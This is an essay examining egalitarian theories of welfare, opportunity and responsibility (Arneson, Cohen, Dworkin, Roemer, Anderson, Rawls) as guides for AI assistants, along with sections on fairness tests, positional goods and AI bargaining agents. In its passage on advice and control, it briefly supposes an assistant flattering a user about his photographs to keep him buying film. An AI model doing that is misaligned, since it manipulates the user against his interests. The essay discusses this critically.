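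These averages don't measure his ability to check the app. If the app misreads a surname, someone who doesn't know the script is less likely to notice and may give a family the wrong ancestor. Shen and Tamkin are particularly concerned about such skills, because programmers who can't find errors can't supervise the AI that writes their code. As AI makes fewer mistakes, checking will matter less in everyday work, but it will still matter where a rare mistake could be disastrous.

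Dependence also gives power to whoever controls the tool. A company can raise the price of the app or withdraw it, and the historian who never learned the script will have to accept the new terms or stop work. Competing apps would protect him from this fairly well. But they wouldn't help if he wanted to understand old handwriting for its own sake, because the functioning he values would then be reading it himself, which an app can't do for him.

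The assistant can usually ask an adult whether he wants the answer or wants to learn, and tell him that people often overestimate how much they learn from being given answers. If he only wants to know who owned the mill in 1640, it should transcribe the page. But a fourteen-year-old doing algebra doesn't know yet which skills she will need, and her homework is meant to change what she can do. Nussbaum's exception for children gives her tutor a good reason to offer a hint even when she asks for the answer.

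## Equal opportunity for welfare and access to advantage

Anyone who wants to give people capabilities and leave them free to choose still has to decide which capabilities matter. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Richard Arneson (1989) doubts that we can judge a capability's value apart from the person's own preferences. He doesn't care, for example, whether he can trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, because he expects never to want to. He proposes that egalitarians give people equal opportunities for welfare.

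He defines welfare as the satisfaction of a person's self-interested preferences, weighted by how much each matters to her. He counts the preferences she would have if she thought calmly and knew all the relevant facts, but allows for habits she will never change. For example, if a friend might in principle come to love poetry but certainly won't, a bottle of cheap wine is a better birthday present than a volume of Shelley.

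Arneson does not want to equalise welfare itself. Two people with the same tastes, abilities and money may gamble for high stakes, and one of them will end up poor. Or one may devote her life to saving whales while the other looks after himself. Arneson sees no injustice in either result, and he doesn't think the whale-saver has made a mistake, because nobody is obliged to maximise their own welfare. The man writing the history of his home town could likewise say that living in a cold flat is neither an injustice to him nor a mistake.

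### Two people at eighteen

Arneson pictures the choices open to a person as a decision tree. Here is a small one for Nadia, who is eighteen. The numbers show how well each outcome would satisfy her preferences over her whole life.

```
Nadia
├── trains as a nurse            (expected value 60)
│     ├── 80%: qualifies    70
│     └── 20%: fails        20
├── works in her uncle's shop    (expected value 45)
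└── drifts between jobs          (expected value 30)
      ├── 50%: likes one    40
      └── 50%: likes none   20
```

A full tree would branch again at every later choice. Tom, also eighteen, wants to be a musician. If he joins a band, he has a 40 per cent chance of 90 and a 60 per cent chance of 40, so the expected value is also 60. Driving a van would give him 45, and drifting 30. Nadia's and Tom's best options are equally good, and so are their second-best and their worst. Arneson therefore counts the trees as equivalent, although Nadia and Tom want different things and may need very different amounts of money.

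Equivalent decision trees are not enough if one person is worse at using them. Suppose Tom is impulsive by nature and has only an even chance of sticking to his best plan. The plan is worth 60 to him if he sticks to it and 30 if he drifts, so on average he can expect 45. Unless Tom is responsible for his lack of discipline, Arneson would have society make up the difference. It could improve his options until the band was worth 90, which would bring the average back to 60, or it could help him to persist. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson gives guardrails at cliff edges, compulsory saving for old age and even bans on dangerous recreational drugs as examples of such help. The theory can therefore justify a good deal of paternalism, even though it seemed to leave people to their own choices.

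The postscript also corrects Arneson's earlier claim that, under equal opportunity for welfare, any remaining inequality would come from factors within people's control. Nadia may work hard and still fail her exams, which leaves her with a welfare of 20, while Tom's band succeeds and he gets 90. A stricter version would require equally prudent people to end up equally well off, but it would rule out a fair bet between friends.

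The original version of equal opportunity for welfare permits too much inequality. Brian Barry imagined that hospital nurses had for years been secretly swapping newborn babies at random. Every baby would have the same prospects at birth, but some would still grow up rich and others poor. Arneson thinks this society would be a little more just than one without the swaps, but still far from just.

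### The man with painful arms

G. A. Cohen agreed with Arneson about the importance of choice but not about what to measure. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) describes a man who cannot use his legs but, like Sen's cheerful man, is very happy. Cohen thinks egalitarians would give him an expensive wheelchair without first asking how happy he is. The case also counts against Arneson's view, because the man's cheerful temperament gives him plenty of opportunity for welfare.

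The man can move his arms better than most people, but his muscles hurt badly afterwards, and only an expensive medicine prevents the pain. Cohen thinks egalitarians would pay for the medicine too. They would be paying because he is in pain, which is a matter of welfare, and not to make up for weak arms.

Cohen therefore proposed equal access to advantage, where advantage includes both resources and welfare. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a weak or unintelligent person may have the same opportunities as everyone else but be less able to use them. In his view, people have a claim to redress for disadvantages that do not reflect their own choices.

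A resourcist might reply that freedom from pain is a resource. Cohen says this would be caring about welfare under another name. But Clayton points out that the envy test from Dworkin's imaginary auction can apply to anything people value, and the man would prefer arms that didn't hurt. If so, Dworkin's theory can justify paying for the medicine, but only because the man himself wants to be rid of the pain.

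Measuring both resources and welfare makes a difference in the case of Jude, a character Cohen takes from Dworkin. Suppose most people need £20,000 a year to reach an average level of welfare. Jude used to need only £10,000, but after reading Hemingway he developed a passion for watching bullfights and now needs £15,000. Equal opportunity for welfare would keep him on £10,000, because he chose the new taste. Equality of resources would give him £20,000. Cohen sees no injustice in giving him the £15,000, but thinks it reasonable to expect him to manage on less than £20,000.

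This is a sensible answer, but Cohen was uneasy about it because he could not say exactly what counts as an advantage and had no systematic way of weighing someone's resources against their welfare. A developer who wanted an AI to equalise access to advantage would have to supply the weights.

### Tastes people did not choose

Dworkin also imagined Louis, who trains himself to need plovers' eggs and ancient claret. Neither Dworkin nor Cohen would pay for them, Dworkin because Louis already has his fair share of resources, and Cohen because Louis chose the taste.

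They disagree about Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, but Paul cannot help hating it. Paul and Fred have equal resources, since Paul could go fishing as often as Fred does. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

Clayton sets out two replies that Dworkin made in *Sovereign Virtue*. Dworkin first argues that nobody fully chooses their tastes. Louis cultivated his because of a deeper conviction about how to live, and he did not choose that conviction. If people must pay only for tastes they are wholly responsible for, nobody has to pay for any, and Cohen's view becomes equality of welfare.

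Dworkin also argues that people do not regard their own convictions as bad luck. It would be bizarre for someone to ask for compensation because he finds Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop. Dworkin makes an exception for tastes that people would rather not have, as when a man can't bear tap water but knows there is no good reason for it.

Cohen had partly answered the second argument in 1989, when he said that someone with an expensive taste in music is usually glad to have the taste and regrets only the price. Clayton uses the envy test to defend Dworkin, pointing out that Paul would not swap his love of photography for Fred's love of fishing. This defence is convincing if Paul takes some pictures and thinks his life is going as well as Fred's. If he can't afford a camera, he may well think Fred's life is going better and still not want to fish.

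An example of Scanlon's did persuade Cohen to change his view. Some religions make believers feel guilty, and most believers did not choose their religion any more than they chose their mother tongue. But they would be unlikely to ask for compensation, because they think they ought to feel guilty. Cohen therefore excluded from compensation any burden that a person would not choose to be rid of. The man who wants to build a monument to his god is different, because he would presumably be delighted if stone were cheaper. Cohen did not find it very odd for him to ask for a subsidy, unless his religion required the monument to be expensive.

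Cohen revised his view again in "Expensive Taste Rides Again". Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, explains the revision with two men, Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Steve deliberately learned to prefer steak to hamburgers when both cost £2. Steak now costs £10, an increase he could not have foreseen. He can buy one steak, which gives him 10 units of welfare, while Harry can buy five hamburgers and get 10 units from each. Cohen would now compensate Steve, because Steve is responsible for his taste but not for the fact that it became expensive.

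Cohen also began to distinguish brute tastes from judgmental ones. A taste is judgmental if the person thinks its object is worth valuing, as lovers of difficult music usually do, and brute otherwise. Cohen's own liking for Diet Coke was brute, since he saw no particular merit in the drink. He decided that society should compensate people for expensive judgmental tastes, even chosen ones, because giving up such tastes would mean "an alienation from what is deep in them". Dworkin had treated people's attachment to their tastes as a reason not to compensate them.

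Knight objects that this means Cohen can refuse compensation to almost nobody. People who deliberately cultivate a taste nearly always do so because they judge something about it to be worthwhile. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why they bothered. If Louis sincerely thinks claret deserves years of study, he may be owed compensation for his taste. Cohen's position would then be very close to equality of welfare, which he had rejected partly because it compensates people like Louis.

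### Comparing people within types

Cohen admitted that his view might leave political philosophers "up to our necks in the free will problem". The economist John Roemer looked for a way to apply the idea without deciding which choices are free. In his method, a society first lists the circumstances for which it does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' education. People with the same circumstances form a type. Roemer then ranks people by effort within their type and compares people with the same rank in different types.

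Suppose a council divides its pupils into two types according to whether their parents went to university. It looks at how many hours a week each pupil studies and what each later earns.

| Effort within own type | University parents: hours | University parents: income | Other parents: hours | Other parents: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25th percentile) | 6 | £24,000 | 2 | £18,000 |
| Middle (50th) | 10 | £32,000 | 5 | £22,000 |
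| High (75th) | 15 | £40,000 | 9 | £29,000 |

A girl of the second type who studies for nine hours does less than the middle pupil of the first type, but more than three-quarters of the pupils of her own type. If pupils of her type generally study less, Roemer attributes this to their circumstances, so he compares her with the pupil of the first type who studies for fifteen hours. He counts the £11,000 difference in their incomes as an inequality of opportunity, but not the £11,000 difference between her and the low-effort pupil of her own type.

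Policies seldom close every gap, so Roemer takes the lower income at each rank and favours the policy that makes the average of these incomes highest. In the table, that average is £23,000. Suppose the council moves its tutoring budget to the second type. Their incomes rise to £22,000, £27,000 and £35,000, while those of the first type fall to £23,000, £30,000 and £37,000. The average of the lower incomes is now £28,000, so Roemer would prefer the new policy.

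The result depends heavily on which circumstances the council lists. If it leaves out illness in the family, it will treat the effects of that illness as lack of effort. If it lists too many circumstances, each type will contain only one pupil, and the council will have nobody to rank her against.

Effort is also hard to observe. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, suggest that universities could use Roemer's method by ranking applicants against others from similar circumstances and admitting the best of each group. But if a university ranked them by test scores, an applicant who had flu in exam week would look as if he hadn't tried. Arif Khan and colleagues add that the method gives no way to choose between the best applicants from two groups when there is only one place.

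### Equality of opportunity in machine learning

Researchers have turned several ideas about opportunity, including Roemer's method, into tests of whether a model treats people fairly. Under the simplest idea, the best-qualified applicant should win, so developers remove race and sex from the data. Arif Khan and colleagues note that models can often reconstruct race and sex from the remaining data. They also cite Bernard Williams's example of a society where anyone may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win.

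Researchers influenced by Rawls's principle of fair opportunity have proposed requirements such as equal selection rates across groups (statistical parity) or equal error rates (equality of odds). Heidari and colleagues adapted Roemer's method in 2019.

These tests can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 and 40. To approve equal numbers, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't. Arif Khan and colleagues see this as an ordinary conflict of values, between rewarding the qualifications people have and giving them a chance to acquire more. They point out that Rawls was concerned with opportunities from childhood onwards, which a model cannot provide by the time it is ranking job applicants. An employer can still improve people's future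 opportunities, for example by setting a short coding test, holding a lottery for interviews among those who pass, and training the people it hires.

Most of these tests count jobs, loans or errors, but do not measure welfare, such as how much a job is worth to the person who gets it.

### The gambler and the inspector

Elizabeth Anderson coined the name "luck egalitarianism" (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014, *Equality of Opportunity*) and applied it to Arneson, Cohen, Dworkin and Roemer, among others. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that they misunderstand equality, because its purpose is to end oppression, not to compensate people for bad luck.

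She objects that luck egalitarians abandon the imprudent. Suppose the man who lost his savings at roulette can no longer heat his home. If he had a fair chance in life and threw it away, a strict luck egalitarian would say that justice doesn't require anyone to help him. Most luck egalitarians avoid this conclusion by proposing that people be required to insure themselves or save, but their reasons for this are paternalistic.

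Anderson also objects that luck egalitarians have to pry into people's lives. To decide whether a gambler deserves help, an official must find out if he is an addict or merely reckless. An AI that divided a city's mobility fund on these principles would have to ask a man with a damaged hip whether he had hurt it racing motorcycles. Anderson would guarantee everyone what they need to live as equal citizens, without asking how they came to need it.

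Cohen had already joked about an inspector from the Ministry of Equality who asks, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He agreed that such surveillance would be intolerable, but he thought this was a reason to limit the pursuit of equality for the sake of privacy, not to equalise something other than welfare. His reply is fair as a point about what equality is, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether the system will ask the question. Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, answers the charge of abandonment by saying that Anderson overlooks moderate positions and exaggerates luck egalitarians' commitment to unregulated markets.

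Arneson (1999) conceded more in his reply. He granted that Anderson had made good points against views he had defended, and he fell back on what he calls responsibility-catering prioritarianism. On this view, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the worse off its recipient is, and the less responsible she is for being badly off. The gambler's recklessness would then lower his priority without ending his claim to help.

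To show that responsibility still matters, Arneson imagines a mountain rescue team that can save only one of three parties: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, and drunken tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings. The park is about to close for good, so the decision cannot affect how future visitors behave. He thinks the children have the strongest claim, and most people would probably agree. But the children's age complicates the example, because he also thinks it is worse to die young. The choice between the climbers and the tourists is a better test of whether recklessness counts, and opinions may be more divided.

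Arneson answers the charge of prying by saying that officials usually lack the information and should use simpler standards as proxies. He accepts that Anderson's guarantees might be good ones, but they still disagree about people above her minimum. If a tax must fall either on the very comfortable or on people just above the minimum, Arneson says it is more just to tax the very comfortable, and he criticises Anderson's theory for not ranking either option above the other.

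Anderson replied to her critics on BEARS, an online review service at Brown University. She wrote that equality is a limit on the reasons for which a state may act, not an outcome to achieve. Her view would therefore be easier to use as a constraint on an AI than as its goal.

### What an AI would have to know

A developer who adopts any of these proposals must still choose a theory of well-being. In 1989 Arneson used a kind of desire theory, but he admitted in a note that it probably needed an account of healthy preferences not itself based on preferences. By 1999 he identified well-being with achieving what is objectively worthwhile. Cohen counted both enjoyment and satisfied preferences as welfare. Roemer's method works with income, health or happiness, so someone must decide which outcome to equalise. But none of the three proposals requires people to pursue their own welfare, since each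 would equalise only the chance of it.

To compare Nadia with Tom by Arneson's original standard, an AI would need to know every option open to them, how likely each outcome was, and how much each person would value it on reflection, measured on a common scale. It would also need to know how good they were at noticing options and sticking to plans, and how far any weakness was their own fault. Arneson expected real agencies to be "staggeringly ignorant" of such facts and noted that people do not fully trust governments to collect them.

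An assistant that talked to Tom every day would have more information about him than a ministry would, and might notice how often he gave up on his plans. That would make the comparison a little more feasible, but it would also give Tom more reason to worry about his privacy, especially if the assistant shared its conclusions with whoever was dividing up public money.

An assistant that helps only one person can use part of Arneson's idea without most of this information. It can look for options the person has missed without comparing him with anyone else or deciding what is his own fault. The historian, for instance, may not know that the county archive hires part-time staff. Telling him would improve his opportunities and leave him to judge what the job was worth. The assistant would need a theory of welfare only if it also tried to work out whether he ought to apply.

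## Who answers for means and who for ends

An assistant that tells the historian about the archive job and leaves him to judge what it is worth follows a division of labour that Rawls proposed for whole societies. In his essay for Sen and Williams, he called it a social division of responsibility. Citizens together are responsible for maintaining equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and for giving everyone a fair share of the other primary goods. Individual citizens, and associations such as churches and clubs, are then responsible for fitting their aims to the shares they can expect.

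Society does not judge whether a citizen's plan of life is worthwhile, provided the plan is compatible with justice. In return, the citizen can't claim a larger share on the grounds that the plan means a lot to him. Rawls argues that the strength of a desire does not show that anybody ought to satisfy it, just as the strength of a conviction does not show that it is true. He thinks religious toleration already works this way, since it gives no weight to how strongly people object to one another's faiths.

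### Milk, bread and beans

Rawls tests the idea on two diners, one content with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wine. Suppose each has £200 a week, and the first needs £20 to eat contentedly while the second needs £140. A government that wanted both to eat contentedly and have the same amount left over would have to move £60 a week from the first man to the second.

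| | Content with beans | Distraught without wine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | £200 | £200 |
| Left after food he is happy with | £180 | £60 |
| Incomes after the transfer | £140 | £260 |
| Left after food he is happy with | £120 | £120 |

Rawls would leave the incomes equal. He admits the two men will not be equally satisfied, but says this is not an objection by itself. The objector must also show that it is unreasonable to expect the second man to manage on £200. Rawls thinks anyone who argues this treats people as "passive carriers of desires", as if cravings just happened to them. The first man has presumably adjusted his tastes over the years to the income he could expect. It would be unfair to charge him £60 a week to spare someone else the results of a "lack of foresight or self-discipline".

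Rawls may be giving the first man too much credit, since the man may never have liked wine. But the argument depends mostly on whether the second man could have learned to enjoy something cheaper.

### What the argument assumes

Rawls says that holding people responsible for their ends is plausible only on three assumptions:

1. People can regulate and revise their ends in the light of the primary goods they expect to have.
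2. There are workable public criteria for comparing people's situations. Rawls thinks primary goods provide them, because of their connection with citizens' highest-order interests.
3. Citizens accept, at least implicitly, the ideal of the person behind the first two assumptions. Otherwise they would be less willing to take on the responsibility.

The first assumption is the most important and the easiest to doubt. Cohen's Paul did not choose his tastes and could not help hating fishing. But Rawls claims only that people have "some part" in forming their ends, and a person can sometimes revise a taste he never chose, as when someone brought up on rich food learns to cook lentils at thirty.

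An end that has shaped a whole life is harder to revise. Suppose a literary translator spends twenty years on her craft, reasonably expecting a modest living from it, and then publishers start using AI. She has shown as much foresight as anyone could ask, so Rawls's reason for refusing the wine lover does not apply to her. He could answer that her lost income is society's responsibility, because income is a primary good. But compensation would replace only some of her wages and not the work itself, and at fifty she may be able to revise her ends only in the sense that she is forced to.

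### Means from the assistant, ends from the user

An assistant following Rawls's division would draw up the historian's half-time budget and look for a cheaper heating tariff, but it would not try to weaken his desire to write the book. An AI dividing a city's mobility fund would likewise ignore how much the amateur racer wanted a new bicycle.

Part of Rawls's argument no longer applies when an assistant has only one user. The man who eats beans can object to the transfer because he would be paying for the wine, but nobody can make that objection if an assistant spends an evening looking for cheap claret. Rawls's claim that adults can take charge of their own lives still applies, but it is a reason to leave the wine lover's taste alone, not to refuse to help him satisfy it.

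Rawls also expected the right standard to vary with the relationship. We choose a friend's birthday present by what the friend will enjoy, doctors consider what a patient needs medically, and teachers may consider how hard a student has tried. An assistant asked about chest pain is in a position more like the doctor's. It can let the user choose his own ends and still tell him to call an ambulance.

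A more serious difficulty concerns means. Rawls asks people to adapt to a *fair* share, which an assistant cannot guarantee. Suppose a cleaner on an unjustly low wage asks for help living on it. A budget and some cheap recipes would help her this month. But an assistant that treats her income as fixed and adjusts only her wants is asking her to meet the citizen's responsibility when society has not met its own. It could at least check whether she is missing a benefit or whether her employer owes her back pay.

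### What two companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both deal with this division without using Rawls's terms. OpenAI introduced the current version of its document on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI organised this version around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

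*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, will fail people in situations they did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces his judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". To be faithful to a user's intent, the model should therefore consider how he might respond to facts he has overlooked or to having more time to think. If he is about to send an angry email, it can suggest that he may regret it. It should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

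This is close to Rawls's division, except that the model may help the user revise his ends. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, summarises the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The historian's case is difficult because he already knows about the cold flat, and it is unclear how many reminders would count as helping him reflect.

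Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mentions well-being directly. It asks Claude, the company's model, to balance a user's immediate desires, right to make decisions about their own life, and long-term flourishing. To give weight to long-term flourishing, Claude needs at least a rough idea of what makes a life go well. Theories of well-being disagree about whether the historian's plan is good for him, so Anthropic gives Claude some of the work that Rawls left to citizens. But in practice, an assistant that mentioned the drawbacks once and then drew up the budget would probably satisfy both companies.

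OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

### Ruth stops wanting to read

Rawls says that each citizen should "adapt" their conception of the good to the share they can expect. Philosophers use nearly the same word, "adaptive", for preferences that have shrunk or shifted to fit poor options, and they regard such preferences as a problem.

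Suppose that before the reading app came out, Ruth went two years without a book and came to feel that she had never cared much for reading. She sincerely tells her assistant this. If the assistant takes her ends as given and looks only for means to them, it will never mention the app.

Sen and Williams warn that inexperience or social conditioning can keep people from wanting things that would be valuable to them. Jon Elster's chapter in the same book, "Sour grapes", is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and comes to believe they are sour. Elster contrasts this kind of change, which happens without the person noticing, with deliberately shaping one's own character. Unlike the fox, a man who trains himself to enjoy beans so that he can afford to write a book has chosen to revise his ends, as Rawls hoped people would.

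The distinction is convincing, but the man and the fox might say the same thing to an assistant. Guessing which of them it is talking to is risky, because a monk would reasonably resent software that treated his simple life as a sign of deprivation.

Instead of guessing, the assistant can often just tell Ruth that the app exists and costs £5 a week. If she is halfway through a novel by the weekend, her indifference probably came from not being able to read. If she isn't interested, she has lost a minute. This works less well when someone's wants have adapted to what other people will allow. A woman who has stopped wanting a job because her husband objects can't try one out for a weekend, and the assistant may learn nothing from her lack of interest in a vacancy. Even so, telling her about the vacancy assumes less than deciding for her whether she wants to work.

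The assistant then has to offer some means that nobody requested, and it can't mention everything. Choosing to mention the reading app rather than a cheaper brand of tea requires a view about which opportunities matter. That view could come from Nussbaum's list or from a survey of what people in Ruth's position have later been glad to hear about. Either would make the assistant slightly less neutral, though an unwanted suggestion imposes much less on people than an unwanted tax.

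### When an assistant shapes the ends

Rawls's division also becomes less clear if whoever supplies the means helps to shape the ends. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to consult assistants when they make long-term plans and choose life goals, so assistants may influence who their users want to be. They also warn that what makes assistants especially helpful, such as fluent conversation and close adaptation to each user, leaves people open to inappropriate influence.

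People who ask for advice are asking for some influence. If the historian asks whether he should go half-time, he expects the assistant to give reasons, and those reasons may change his mind.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's rule is that its model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a particular perspective, and it should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. A model that followed the rule would not praise the historian's plan merely to please him. But even an objective answer has to mention something first, and he may be less keen on the plan if the answer opens with the cold flat than if it opens with the finished book. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user's ends will stay the same while they discuss means.

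### Advice and control

Suppose a man tells his AI assistant that he is bored, and it suggests film photography. He loves it, and within a year he is spending £150 a month that he can't spare. Under Rawls's division of responsibility, he should fit his hobby to his income. He might object that he would never have taken up the hobby without the assistant.

One reply is that advice need not be control. People get their ends from parents, teachers, novels and friends, and if influence removed responsibility, nobody would be responsible for any end. The photographer knew he was getting a suggestion, and he could have ignored it without losing anything or asked someone else. A friend who got him started by lending him a camera would not owe him film for the rest of his life.

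The friend might still have smaller obligations to the photographer. He should have mentioned what film costs, and he should be willing to help if the photographer wants to cut down. An assistant seems to have the same obligations. They become much stronger if the company earned a commission on the film and hid this, or if the assistant flattered the photographer about his pictures to keep him buying. In that case the photographer has a complaint against the company that the wine lover never had against the man who ate beans.

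An assistant also differs from a friend in how it remembers. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Model Spec includes guidance on using past chats and memories, which are meant to help the model understand what a person wants. But if the assistant suggested photography and its notes say that the man wants to be a photographer, it may take its own suggestion as evidence of his aims and recommend a better camera. Developers could reduce this risk by having the assistant record which aims came from the user and which it proposed, and ask him again about the ones it proposed before spending much of his money on them.

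If developers judge an assistant by how satisfied its users are, it could also do well by teaching the wine lover to like beans. He might end up content with his £200, as Rawls wanted, but Rawls made him responsible for adjusting his own tastes. He is still doing that if he asks for help in learning to enjoy cheaper food, but the assistant has taken over if it starts arguing against claret unprompted.

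Some people do not want to choose their own ends. A man of twenty-two might ask an assistant to choose his career and promise to do whatever it says. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful and a little priggish, and following the advice would still be his decision. The assistant could tell him which career it thinks would suit him and why. Because of his promise, it should probably also make the best case it can for a different career before he enrols on a course.

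## Competition when every user gets more means

The historian's AI assistant told him that the county archive hires part-time staff. The tip was valuable partly because few other people knew about the jobs. If everyone in the county had a similar assistant, the assistants might tell forty people about the same two jobs and offer to improve their applications, but the archive would still hire only two of them.

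### Goods that depend on what others have

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted them with material goods such as food and clothes, which everyone can have more of as the economy grows. Positional goods stay scarce however rich a society becomes, or get worse as more people use them. For example, everyone may eventually earn enough for a cottage on a quiet lake, but the shore has room for only twenty, and squeezing in more would spoil the quiet.

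Philosophers mostly use a definition that Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift published in 2006, and that Brighouse had already given in *More on Positional Goods* (2004). A good is positional, on this definition, if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. A degree is positional when people use it to get a job, even though universities can award as many degrees as they like. The cottage may not be positional, since its owner can enjoy the lake without comparing his cottage with anyone else's. *Recovering Hirsch's insights* (Tyssedal 2026) argues that Hirsch's idea is more basic than this definition. The degree example gives that argument some support, because a degree loses value as others graduate only if there are too few good jobs for all of them.

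First place in a queue is purely positional, but most goods are only partly so. A degree gives its holder an advantage over people without one, but it can also help them understand the world, and would do so even if everyone had one. Money is partly positional too. If all incomes double, everyone can eat better, but the same person still outbids the rest for the last cottage.

Rawls's primary goods also differ in whether one person can have more without others having less. Not everyone can be the magistrate, and other people's esteem may be partly relative, but one person's freedom of worship doesn't reduce her neighbour's. An AI that tried to increase everyone's primary goods would therefore succeed with some and only intensify the competition for others. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power would reflect part of this problem, because it includes a person's chance of reaching a goal given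 what she expects others to do.

### Two applicants and one prize

Suppose Leila and Owen compete for a prize worth 100 to either of them. Each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If Leila makes *x* units of effort, Owen makes *y*, and each unit costs *c*, then

*Leila's expected gain = 100 × x / (x + y) − c × x*

Suppose *c* is 1 and both make 25 units. Each wins half the time, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. If Leila raised her effort to 30 units, she would win about 54.5 per cent of the time and expect to gain 24.5. If she cut it to 20, she would expect to gain 24.4. Neither can do better if only one of them changes effort, so this is the equilibrium.

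Then AI halves the cost of effort. If both stayed at 25 units, each would spend 12.5 and gain 37.5. But Leila could now raise her effort to about 46 units, win nearly 65 per cent of the time and gain almost 42. Owen has the same incentive, so they settle at 50 units each. Each does twice as much work as before but still spends 25 and wins half the time.

| Who has AI | Leila's chance of winning | Leila's expected gain | Owen's expected gain |
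|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only Leila | 67% | 44 | 11 |
| Both | 50% | 25 | 25 |

Leila does better with AI whether or not Owen has it, and the same is true of Owen. A company could charge each of them 10 for it. Both would pay and end up with 15 instead of 25, so only the company would gain. *Positional Goods and Upstream Agency* observes that philosophers usually discuss the people who compete for positional goods and say less about the suppliers who shape the competition.

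An assistant aligned only with its user would not change this result. Gabriel and colleagues warn that when everyone would do best by cooperating but each person can gain by defecting, such an assistant may treat defection as the rational choice.

The model leaves out anything the effort produces apart from a winner. If Leila and Owen run laboratories racing to test a vaccine, each unit of effort might also be worth 0.4 to other people. Doubling the total from 50 units to 100 would raise that benefit from 20 to 40, without either of them giving up more than before. A contest can also be useful because it reveals who is best at something. Job applications are supposed to do this, but AI may make them a less reliable guide to who is the best candidate.

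### Applications that anyone can write

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used an AI model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and the website's records showed how long many of the applicants had spent on their proposals.

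| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Chance that an application wins (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut that helps as much as a tailoring score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |

The later figures in the last three rows come from jobs posted after late March 2024. On these averages, applicants together spent roughly 43 minutes on each job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes afterwards. Each application took less time, but the number of applications grew enough to raise the total. In the contest model, total spending also rises when competing becomes easier and draws in new contestants. Two people spend 50 between them on a prize of 100, while four people spend 75. AI may not explain the whole increase, because the share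 of applications from newcomers who had never won a job on the site also rose, from 13 per cent in the first period to 21 per cent in the second.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal usually tailored it better, and those who made that effort were more likely to do the job well if hired. Among proposals written by the freelancing website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. Tailoring also stopped predicting who would complete the job successfully, so employers had good reason to give it less weight.

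To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using the earlier data and simulated it with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. This probably overstates the change so far, because employers in the later period still gave some weight to well-tailored proposals. The simulation also shows a loss that was absent from the contest between Leila and Owen, because they were equally good and it didn't matter to anyone else which of them won.

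### Bargaining with a weaker agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their unwanted belongings. Claude asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then haggled in an office chat channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

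For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. The participants were colleagues trading small things, so the results may not carry over to a tenant whose agent faces a landlord's. But tenants who can't tell they are getting a bad deal are unlikely to demand a better agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar advantage in simulated sales, where larger models of the same family got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

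If everyone has the stronger agent, the price advantage disappears, but people can still benefit from trades they wouldn't otherwise have made. The agents in the run that counted made 186 deals, and 46 per cent of the participants who answered the question said they would pay for such a service. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that AI delegates raised the total gains in a negotiation among several people, and improved even the trades that people proposed without AI. Giving everyone an agent can therefore leave both sides better off, even though they compete over price.

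### Many agents and one calendar

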